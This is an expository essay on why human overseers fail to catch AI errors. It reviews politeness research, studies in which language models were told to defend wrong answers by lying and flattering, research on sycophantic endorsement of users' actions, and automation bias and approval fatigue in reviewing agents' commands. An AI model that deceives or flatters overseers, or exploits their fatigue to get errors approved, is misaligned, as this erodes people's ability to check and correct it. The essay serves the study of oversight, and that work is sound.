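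Overseers lack the protection that most of these chatbot users had, because an analyst who must approve a sales summary has to read it, including any persuasive wording, whether or not the subject interests them. But the analyst can check the summary by dividing 10 by 40, whereas a voter cannot look up a correct answer on basic income. Wording and length probably matter most when the overseer has no such check, as with the people who had to judge a model's answers to exam questions they could not have answered themselves.

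## How do the conventions of conversation make objecting costly?

An analyst who works out that 10 out of 40 is 25%, not the 20% given in the report, still has to raise the objection. Conversation researchers have studied why objecting to another person usually takes more effort than agreeing. If the same is true with AI systems, a stock phrase could make people less likely to object to a claim even if it doesn't convince them that the claim is true.

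### Why agreeing is easier

In 1984, the conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz used recordings of everyday talk to describe how people respond to each other's opinions. Agreement usually comes promptly and in plain words. Disagreement tends to come late, after a silence or a "well", and often begins with partial agreement ("yes, but"). If someone calls a film wonderful, a friend who liked it can repeat the word, while a friend who was bored has to work out how to reply. Conversation analysts call this pattern a preference for agreement. The term refers to the usual form of the replies, not to what anyone privately wants. The pattern reverses when people criticise themselves. After "I'm hopeless at sums", the prompt and easy reply is to disagree.

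Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) offers an explanation. People want others to approve of them and not to impose on them, and Brown and Levinson call these two wants "face". Pointing out a mistake threatens the other person's face. The theory estimates how serious a threat is by adding three things:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious their culture considers the act. The formula has no units, but it can predict which of two objections will be more awkward. As W rises, people move from a blunt statement to a softened one, then to a hint, and finally to saying nothing, which for an overseer often means approving the error.

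### Points that seem already settled

Some phrases make a claim harder to object to by treating it as common knowledge. Suppose the model's next message is "As we've established, unit sales rose 20%, so we should order 20% more stock." The sentence recommends an order but presupposes the rise in sales, so the analyst can dispute the recommendation without questioning the sales figure. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that when a speaker takes something for granted and nobody protests, the conversation usually continues as if everyone had accepted it.

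To object, the analyst has to leave the question of stock and reopen an earlier one. The word "we" also makes objecting harder because it includes the analyst among those who established the figure, so correcting it now means admitting to having let it pass.

If the analyst did check the figure earlier, "as we've established" is a fair reminder and saves time. The claim is also easier to verify in a written chat than in speech, because the analyst can scroll up and see whether anyone checked the figure. Nobody seems to have tested whether overseers accept more errors when a model uses such phrases.

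### "Something else" and "anything else"

The clearest experiment on a single word comes from medicine. Patients often bring more than one problem to a doctor and leave without mentioning all of them. *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment with 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and Pennsylvania and 224 patients with acute conditions. Before the visit, patients listed what they wanted to discuss. Each doctor saw four patients as usual, watched a training video and then saw about seven more. In these later visits, once the patient had described the main problem, the doctor asked one of two questions, assigned at random: "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else".

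People usually say "I have some pain" but "I don't have any pain", so a question with "any" slightly favours the answer no. Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% answered yes to the "something" question and 53% to the "anything" question, according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary by the US agency that funded the work.

In ordinary visits, 37% of patients with more than one concern left with a non-trivial one unmet. The "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns compared with those visits (odds ratio 0.154), which would reduce the 37% to about 8%. The "anything" question did not differ significantly from ordinary visits (p = 0.122). Each question's effect on unmet concerns was compared only with ordinary visits, so these results alone don't prove that "something" works better than "anything". The gap between 90% and 53% is better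 evidence that the word itself mattered.

Neither question made visits longer or led patients to raise more concerns they had not listed beforehand. The "something" question therefore seems to have helped patients mention problems they already had in mind. A similar question might help an overseer voice an existing doubt about the sales figure, but wouldn't necessarily help someone who had not noticed the error.

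A later British trial found no such difference. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, assigned 21 doctors to ask about "some other concerns", to ask about "any other concerns" or to consult as usual, and recruited 320 patients. Of the 252 patients with complete answers, nine left without raising something they had planned to discuss (four in the "some" group, two in the "any" group and three in the usual-care group). The rate was only about 8% even among patients who had planned to raise more than one concern, so neither question could have lowered it much. In consultations without the scripted questions, about half of patients raised a further issue unprompted.

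Leydon and colleagues, who included Heritage, warn against comparing the two studies directly. The British one was a feasibility study with only descriptive statistics, and it included long-standing problems as well as new ones. "Are there some other concerns" is also less natural English than "is there something else". Still, the effect of one word isn't guaranteed, and Leydon and colleagues suggest that when a doctor asks may matter more than the choice of word.

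The comparison with the doctors is weak evidence that a chatbot's "let me know if you have any questions" discourages questions. The doctors asked directly, looked at the patient and waited for an answer, while the chatbot's closing line needs no answer. "Any" is also the normal word after "if", so it probably encourages a "no" less there than it does in a question.

The timing may be a bigger problem. Doctors asked early, before exploring the main complaint, but a closing offer comes when the answer is finished, and it usually invites an addition, such as a chart, rather than a correction. "Is there something in these figures that looks wrong to you?" would be closer to the question that worked, but it could also prompt objections to correct figures. The medical studies did not have this problem because the concerns patients listed were real.

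### How pilots challenge each other

Pilots often have to tell each other that something is wrong, and the wording can have serious consequences. In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines short descriptions of incidents in which the other pilot had made an error, such as flying towards a thunderstorm. The participants wrote down exactly what they would say.

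Captains mostly used commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers mostly hinted, as in "That return at 25 miles looks mean", which mentions the storm on the radar and leaves the captain to work out the rest. When the risk was high, captains gave even more commands (63% of their requests, up from 47%). First officers made more statements about what the crew needed to do (16%, up from 4%), but they still hinted most often. Captains and first officers differed in the same way, though less strongly, among 376 pilots from three European countries. Women's choices also depended on rank rather than gender.

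First officers were also cautious about their own actions. In Fischer's final report to NASA, *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, 57% of first officers' statements about what they might do themselves were requests for permission, while captains announced what they would do 91% of the time.

The effect of rank fits politeness theory, but the theory also implies that people will be less direct about more embarrassing mistakes, and pilots did not generally behave this way. In low-risk situations, first officers were more direct about major errors than minor ones. They became less direct about embarrassing errors only when the risk was high, which is when a missed hint would do the most harm. A major error is both more embarrassing and more urgent to correct, so the effects of embarrassment and urgency are hard to separate.

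Fischer and Orasanu also asked 63 pilots how effective each kind of wording would be. Captains and first officers both rated statements of shared obligation ("I think we need to deviate right about now") above commands, even when the risk was high. They rated any request as more effective, and no less direct, when it came with a reason. But the researchers' definition of effectiveness included keeping a good atmosphere in the crew, which put blunt commands at a disadvantage. The pilots were also rating sentences on paper that nobody had to act on.

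Evidence from real flights is less favourable to soft wording. In *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) coded 1,725 utterances from the cockpit recordings of eight accidents. Subordinates spoke more tentatively and indirectly than superiors, and this softening was a factor when crew members failed to get a new topic discussed or a suggestion accepted by the captain. On a 1978 flight to Portland, the captain wanted a weight estimate based on another fifteen minutes in the air. The flight engineer answered, "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." Someone replied "Right", and the aircraft later ran out of fuel and crashed.

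These transcripts come only from accidents, and crew members may have softened the suggestions they were least sure of, which captains might have rejected however they were phrased. Even so, after a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain about continuing an approach, US investigators recommended exercises in voicing concerns assertively, the Flight Safety Foundation reports.

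Overseers have formal authority over the system they check, so they are closer in rank to captains than to first officers, and captains in the cockpit studies had little trouble being direct. Overseers who believe the model knows far more than they do might still behave like first officers, but the studies did not test differences in expertise.

### Are people polite to machines?

Several experiments in the 1990s suggested that people are polite to computers. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, had 30 people do a task with a text-based computer and then rate its performance. People who answered the questions on the same computer rated it more highly than those who answered on paper or on another identical computer. A second study, with 30 people and a computer that used a voice, gave the same result. Participants seemed to hold back criticism when they gave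 their ratings on the computer they were rating. However, each condition had only about ten people.

This work helped establish a theory called "Computers Are Social Actors", which holds that people apply the rules of human interaction to computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the original study behind the theory and found that people no longer treated desktop computers like humans. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may occur only with new kinds of technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* uses this suggestion to predict that people will respond socially to chatbots, which are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. The prediction is reasonable, but it may stop holding as chatbots become ordinary office tools.

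The opposite view is that people should object more freely to software because they won't hurt anyone's feelings. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* points out that an insult does not hurt an AI assistant. In Brown and Levinson's terms, a machine has no face, or public self-image, to threaten, so people have one less reason to soften an objection.

Shechtman and Horowitz provide some of the best evidence on this view in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003). They asked 130 students to rank twelve items, such as a flashlight and a mirror, by their value for surviving in a desert. Each student then discussed the ranking by text with a partner, whom the researchers had described as either a computer program or a student next door. The partner's replies came from the same script in both cases.

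Students who believed they were talking to a person wrote longer comments than those who believed they were talking to a computer, and made about four times as many remarks that managed the relationship (11.9 on average, compared with 2.8). They complimented, agreed, deferred and asked for opinions more often. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) similarly found that people deferred more to an interviewer they believed was human than to a computer.

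But the students did not use their freedom from courtesy to argue with the computer. They gave it less advice and fewer instructions than they gave the supposed person. They also made no more hostile remarks to it, and if anything fewer. These remarks included negative feedback such as "You're wrong." Perhaps the students saw little point in arguing when it would not change the program's responses. Current chatbots do respond to objections, so people may now have more reason to make them.

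Shechtman and Horowitz also varied the partner's wording while keeping its advice about the items the same. The partner said the flashlight "needs to be rated higher" in the assertive version and asked whether it should "maybe" be higher in the polite one. Assertive wording led students to push back with more advice and commands of their own when they believed the partner was a person, but wording made no significant difference when they believed it was a computer. This tests phrasing more closely than most studies of politeness to machines do, and it gives little support to the idea that a machine's tone changes how much people resist. However, the researchers counted remarks and did not measure whether students accepted bad advice, and the scripted partner was far less fluent than a current model.

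Even if overseers feel no need to be polite to a model, they may worry about looking foolish if they object and the model turns out to be right. The objection may also affect a person, such as the colleague who generated the report or the manager waiting for it, and then the ordinary rules of politeness apply.

When a listener hesitates after hearing a claim, the speaker often notices and softens it before the listener has to disagree. An overseer also loses some of this help in a text chat, because the model receives only what the overseer types. An analyst who stares at the 20% for a minute, unconvinced, and then types "thanks" has sent no sign of doubt.

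## Do acknowledgments and praise lower resistance?

If the analyst does type out the doubt, the model might reply "I see why you'd think that, but the figure is right", or open with "Sharp question" before repeating the 20%. The acknowledgment could discourage a second objection by making the doubt feel dealt with, and the compliment could do so by making it feel ungracious to keep arguing. The most direct evidence on both comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 3,563 text conversations in which an advisor, usually a language model, argued for an answer they had assigned, right or wrong.

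### Advisors with an answer to defend

In each of four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it also moves forwards). Participants then discussed five of the questions with the advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The model's instructions were to persuade the person of the assigned answer, build rapport, and lie if it helped. Participants knew that the advisor might not always be correct.

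The advisor's record on the first four questions differed between groups. On the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant.

| Experiment | Participants | Advisor | Advisor's record on the first four questions | Feedback on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | GPT-4.5 | Always, half the time or never right | Yes |
| 2 | 128 | GPT-4.5 | Always, half the time or never right | No |
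| 3 | 420 | GPT-4.5, in conversation or as a one-line hint | Always or never right | Half of the participants |
| 4 | 386 | GPT-5 or another participant | Always right or right half the time | Yes |

Jones and colleagues then labelled every conversation for 14 features. "Acknowledgment" meant validating a point before correcting it, as in "that's a common thought", and "flattery" meant complimenting the person's intelligence or reasoning, as in "great logic!" Two of the researchers labelled 140 conversations by hand, and GPT-5.5 labelled the full set. The two researchers agreed moderately well, scoring 0.63 for acknowledgment and 0.53 for flattery on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All 140 conversations came from the third experiment, so nobody checked the labels for GPT-5 or human advisors.

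The models acknowledged the other view in 57% of conversations, compared with 25% for human advisors, and used flattery in 33%, compared with 3%.

### Acknowledging a doubt

Models acknowledged the other person's view more often when they were defending a wrong answer (odds ratio 1.68), but a phrase like "I see why you'd think that" is only a weak warning sign. If a model did this in half of its conversations about right answers, it would do so in about 63% of those about wrong answers. If one output in five were wrong, seeing the phrase would then raise the chance of an error only from 20% to 24%. These models were also told to defend falsehoods, and a model that makes an honest mistake may write differently.

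However, when the model and the participant started out disagreeing, models that acknowledged the other view had much lower odds of persuading the participant (odds ratio 0.39). For example, if models that didn't acknowledge the other view won 70% of these arguments, models that did would win 48%.

This doesn't show that acknowledging a doubt backfires, because someone who types "that doesn't sound right" gives the model a doubt to acknowledge and is also harder to persuade in the first place. When Jones and colleagues analysed the features together and controlled for whether the participant had disagreed or asked probing questions, acknowledgment was no longer significantly associated with the outcome. The simplest explanation is that acknowledgments were more common in conversations where people were already resisting. Acknowledgment could still have a modest effect in either direction.

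The label also covers both ritual acknowledgments and replies that go on to answer the doubt. Older research on persuasion suggests that the difference matters. In 1991, the communication researcher Mike Allen pooled experiments on "two-sided" messages, which mention the opposing case as well as their own, and Daniel O'Keefe did the same with a larger set in 1999. Both found that two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answered the objection they raised, and slightly less persuasive if they left it unanswered. O'Keefe found an exception in advertising, where admitting a drawback made an advertisement more credible without making it less persuasive.

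This evidence suggests that "I see why you might expect a different figure, but this one holds up" would, if anything, make the sales figure slightly less convincing. The comparison is loose, because an unanswered objection in a speech or leaflet may be new to the audience, whereas the analyst has already raised the doubt. A reply without the acknowledgment would probably ignore that doubt, and the pooled experiments did not test replies of that kind.

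Answering an objection might persuade the analyst more, but it would also give the analyst more to check. To defend the 20%, the model would have to write something false like "you may be dividing by 40, but the right base is 50", which would show the analyst where the mistake is. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models made false statements in 94% of conversations when defending wrong answers and in 7% when defending right ones.

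### "I don't mean to sound arrogant, but"

A disclaimer, like an acknowledgment, is meant to prevent a bad reaction. In 2008, the psychologist Amani El-Alayli and colleagues found that disclaimers could backfire. A speaker who began a boastful remark with "I don't mean to sound arrogant, but" came across as more arrogant than one who simply made the remark, probably because the disclaimer led listeners to look for arrogance.

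Claims of candour may have a similar problem. In a 2006 study of recorded conversations, Derek Edwards and Alessandra Fasulo found that people often use phrases like "to be honest" when they give an unwelcome opinion or an answer that falls short of what the other person wanted. Listeners who have learned this pattern might become more alert when they hear one. "Honest caveat" might likewise make overseers read the next sentence more carefully, which would help if the caveat concerned the error but otherwise waste their attention.

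Neither study tested whether people accept the claim that follows. El-Alayli and colleagues measured impressions of a speaker, and Edwards and Fasulo described when people use honesty phrases, not how well the phrases work. An overseer may also care less about a model's character than about a colleague's.

### Compliments

Flattery shows the opposite pattern to acknowledgment. The table gives odds ratios for persuading participants who initially disagreed with the model. A value above 1 means the model persuaded these participants more often when the feature was present.

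| Feature | On its own | All features together | In the model's opening message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.49 |
| Acknowledgment | 0.39 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Misleading statements | 1.51 | 1.58 | Not significant |

The figures in the first column could easily mislead, because persuading someone may sometimes lead to flattery. One of the examples in the definition of flattery is "you're spot on!", which a model might well write after the participant has come to agree with it.

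Jones and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. They analysed the features together, because models often flatter and mislead in the same conversation. They also labelled the model's opening message separately, since it came before most of the exchange. Participants always wrote first, so the researchers adjusted for the length of the participant's first message, whether it was a question or a statement, and whether it disagreed or probed. After these adjustments, flattery was the only feature of the model's opening message that predicted success. Its odds ratio was 2.49, which corresponds to winning about 85% of arguments with an opening compliment if the model would win 70% without one.

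Even this result is a correlation. If two participants write first messages of the same length and type, but one is warm and the other curt, the model may compliment only the warm participant, who would have been more agreeable anyway. Jones and colleagues accept that only random assignment would settle the question. A program could do this by adding a compliment to a random half of the advisor's opening messages.

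Persuasion doesn't require compliments. GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations and still won 83% of the disagreements on their first questions. GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations on the same questions. We can't compare the two models' success rates directly, because the fourth experiment recruited older participants from the general public.

It is also unclear whether compliments increase acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. The analysis adjusted for whether the assigned answer was true, but it gives no separate results for true and false answers. If compliments increase acceptance of both equally, they shift only the decision criterion, meaning people accept answers more readily but are no worse at telling right from wrong.

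Some users dislike stock praise so much that it may raise their resistance. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users there saw openers such as "Excellent" and closers such as "Would you like me to..." as signs of sycophancy, and said these phrases made them distrust the system. One user described screaming inside after every reply. People who post about flattery are probably more sensitive to it than most.

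### Whether people learn that the advisor was wrong

Jones and colleagues ran their experiments mainly to find out whether people adjust to an advisor's record, and they used random assignment to test this. The clearest test is the last question of the third experiment. Each participant had originally answered it correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the advisor argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many switched to it.

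| Advisor's record so far | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

When people got feedback after each question, they relied far more on the advisor that had been right. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no significant difference (38% versus 48%). But feedback can also lead people to accept wrong advice. Among people who had learned that their advisor had always been right, two thirds gave up a correct answer the first time the advisor was wrong.

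People sometimes noticed that an advisor was unreliable and followed it anyway. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, participants rated the always-wrong advisor as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but on the last question they followed the two about equally often (89% and 90% of the time). In the first experiment, participants who had just seen four errors rated the advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still took its advice 61% of the time. Participants had low confidence in their own answers to those last questions, so following even a poor advisor may have seemed no worse than guessing.

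Across all groups in the third experiment, 42% of participants switched to the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint that only stated the answer. Compliments and acknowledgments may account for part of the gap, but the conversations also contained arguments, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

Conversation also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the first four questions, among people who received no feedback and disagreed with the advisor, 81% came to accept its answer after a conversation when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.93 with conversations and −0.21 with hints. The criterion was −0.41 with conversations and 0.57 with hints, which means that people who talked to the advisor were much readier to accept its answers. But they also had something to judge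 those answers by. Reducing a model's replies to bare answers would remove this benefit along with the flattery.

The model sometimes gave in when people pushed back. When it was defending a wrong answer, it abandoned that answer in 11% of conversations with people who had disagreed at the start, compared with 3% of those with people who had agreed. It abandoned a right answer only once in 1,467 conversations. Overseers can't count on pushback to work, since GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations.

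### Validation without a friendly tone

Besides praising a person's reasoning, a model can validate them by saying that what they did was right, and there is experimental evidence on this. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed users' actions, and found that on average the models did so 49% more often than people did. In cases from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

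Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how endorsement affects people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. Endorsement made people feel more in the right, by 2.04, 1.53 and 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. It also made them less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10%. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

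One of these experiments, with 804 participants, comes close to separating wording from content. Cheng and colleagues wrote each endorsement and each criticism in two styles, one warm, informal and human-like, the other neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. Endorsing people's conduct rather than criticizing it affected both, and style did not change that effect.

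Style had only a small effect, and only on moral trust, meaning belief in the model's integrity. Endorsement raised moral trust less when the reply was warm, perhaps because flattery is easier to recognise in a friendly reply. In another experiment, some participants believed the reply came from a person and others believed it came from an AI system. Those who believed it came from an AI system trusted the source less, but its endorsement influenced them just as much.

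Validation in a neutral tone may be hard to detect. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated endorsing and critical models as equally objective. The endorsing replies rarely told people outright that they were right. One person had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, and a model replied that the actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A filter that deleted "Great question" and "You're absolutely right" would not change that sentence. It might also remove the cues that the Reddit users used to spot sycophancy.

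These results apply to oversight only indirectly. The participants were judging their own behaviour, and the model told many of them what they wanted to hear. An overseer judges the model's work, and the difficult case is when the two disagree. The closest parallel is an overseer with a stake in the output, such as an analyst who has already told a manager that sales rose by 20% and asks the model to confirm it. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism rather than endorsement.

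### Approval and accuracy

Participants in all three experiments rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked whether people also prefer a less reliable assistant in everyday tasks. They tested four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence, while staying respectful. They instructed the "soft" version to acknowledge the user's perspective before raising any concern, and the "hard" version to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline version had no special instructions.

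On ordinary knowledge questions, all four versions scored 53 or 54%. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the baseline with 60%, the soft version with 45% and the hard version with 9%.

Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction, giving it an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard version. They also trusted it less than the baseline (3.73 compared with 4.26). The soft version, which was instructed to acknowledge first, did no better than the baseline on any of these ratings. This may be because the baseline already validated users in 78% of its replies on a separate test.

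The differences in manner had little visible effect on what people did. Participants changed their opinion ratings in 36 to 39% of discussions with each version, and the number of messages they exchanged did not differ significantly either. They lost confidence in their opinion more often with the objective version (14% of discussions) than with the baseline (4%), but the overall difference between the four versions just missed significance after correction for multiple tests. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

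Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked either being contradicted or the way the objective version contradicted them. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Participants did not have to catch errors, and the policy questions had no right answers. The study is therefore more a reason to be cautious about satisfaction ratings than a test of whether people push back.

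### The case against each phrase

There is almost no evidence that "I see why you'd think that, but" quiets people. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, the phrase was associated with failure to persuade, apparently because it tends to appear when someone is already objecting. Older research on two-sided messages also suggests that mentioning an objection without answering it makes a message slightly less persuasive.

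The evidence against praise is stronger but incomplete. People were more likely to give up their own answer when the model's first message complimented them, even after adjustment for how they had opened the conversation, but nobody has yet tested this by adding or removing compliments at random. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that validation changes people's judgments, and that the effect comes from what the reply endorses rather than its warmth. On present evidence, overseers have more reason to be wary of a reply that agrees with them than of one that praises their question.

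## What happens when overseers are busy and the system is usually right?

In the experiments so far, most participants judged a small number of outputs and had little else to do. An overseer at work may have to check hundreds, nearly all of them correct, on top of other duties. This makes automation bias a particular risk. Psychologists coined the term in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits, so the problem long predates chatbots and their stock phrases.

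### Why attention moves elsewhere

Checking takes time, and when a system is usually right, most checks find no error. Suppose an analyst needs two minutes to check a sales report and always finds the error if there is one. If one report in five is wrong, the analyst spends ten minutes checking, on average, for each error found. If one in a hundred is wrong, that rises to 200 minutes. The analyst loses that time immediately, while a missed error may harm someone else months later.

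Rare errors also change how much evidence an overseer should want before objecting. In signal detection theory, the best criterion is

c = (1/d′) × ln[(share wrong × harm of accepting a wrong output) / (share right × harm of rejecting a right one)]

In the invented example, overseers who read bare text had a d′ of 1.53. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, and accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a correct one, their best criterion is −2.54. They then make the most correct decisions by approving nearly everything, including 96% of the wrong outputs. If accepting a wrong output is 50 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best criterion is about 0. Overseers then accept only 22% of the wrong outputs, but they also reject 23% of the correct ones, which is a lot to expect of busy people.

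People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to search cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. Complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. An overseer who understands the system well may therefore still miss its errors when busy.

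### Following wrong advice and missing what the system missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the analyst approves the 20% figure. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If one warehouse never sent its sales figures and the model's summary leaves this out, the analyst makes an omission error by approving the summary. The summary contains no false claim to check and no phrase that points to the missing figures.

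The classic experiment on busy overseers and a system that is usually right is *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). Skitka gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same study in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

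Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. They could have spotted the mistakes by looking at the gauges or the map.

Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.7, because the aid helped so much with the ordinary events. The published abstract reports that people without the aid did better, but this depends on which events one counts.

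Students don't seem to have made these errors because they trusted the aid too much. They guessed that it was about 82% reliable at announcing events and at giving instructions, when it was 94% reliable at both. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it fits the attention account better than the idea that people simply believed the aid.

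Later evidence from medicine supported this. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, many of them on software that advises clinicians. They pooled the suitable studies and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

### When objecting takes more work

A newer experiment directly varied how much effort it took to object. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with one plain sentence that gave a value, attributed it to "the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. Half of the participants could reject a suggestion with a click, while the others also had to enter the right value.

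People who had to enter a value made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. They also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though this difference disappeared after adjusting for age, attitudes and other factors. They seem to have become less willing to reject suggestions, rather than worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Searching for the right value may instead have shown some people that the suggestion was correct. A company that requires a written reason for every rejection could similarly expect fewer needless objections but more undetected errors, which is a bad trade if the errors are expensive.

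People missed some errors for reasons other than saving effort. They caught 82% of the errors that involved mistyped or invented digits and about 77% of those that used a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference.

People did equally well on the last seven suggestions whether the first three had all been right or all been wrong. But three cases may be too few to build a habit, and the last seven contained four errors, so the experiment tested the effect of effort, not of long experience with a reliable system.

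### Clinicians with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

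| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. The suggestion was only a category on a standard scale, with no boosters or compliments.

Few trials have used language models so far. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and let them consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using such systems. The trial had no group without advice, so part of the gap reflects the help that correct advice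 would have given. It also did not vary the wording of the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

Clinicians may not check everything, even when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases.

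*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had recruited experts for tasks that suited their work, whereas five of the nine had used online workers with no stake in the result. Some of the bias measured in experiments may therefore come from people hurrying through a task they don't care about. Such experiments would be a poor guide to how a surgeon behaves, but perhaps a fair guide to how an employee behaves after approving dozens of routine reports that week.

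### Approving what an agent does

The workload is heaviest for people who supervise agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents wear down the abilities people need to oversee them. Users must pursue a goal while judging each step, following long streams of reasoning, plans and tool calls that arrive faster than anyone can read them. After approving many requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. This is a position paper that reports no new experiment, but developers have begun to publish relevant figures.

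Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before it ran commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Many users had stopped reading them altogether, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show overreliance, because most of the commands were presumably safe.

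To measure overreliance, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is close to the 3% of all requests that ordinary users reject.

Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic check that replaces the requests and that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. The post does not report how often they rejected safe commands, so we can't tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve.

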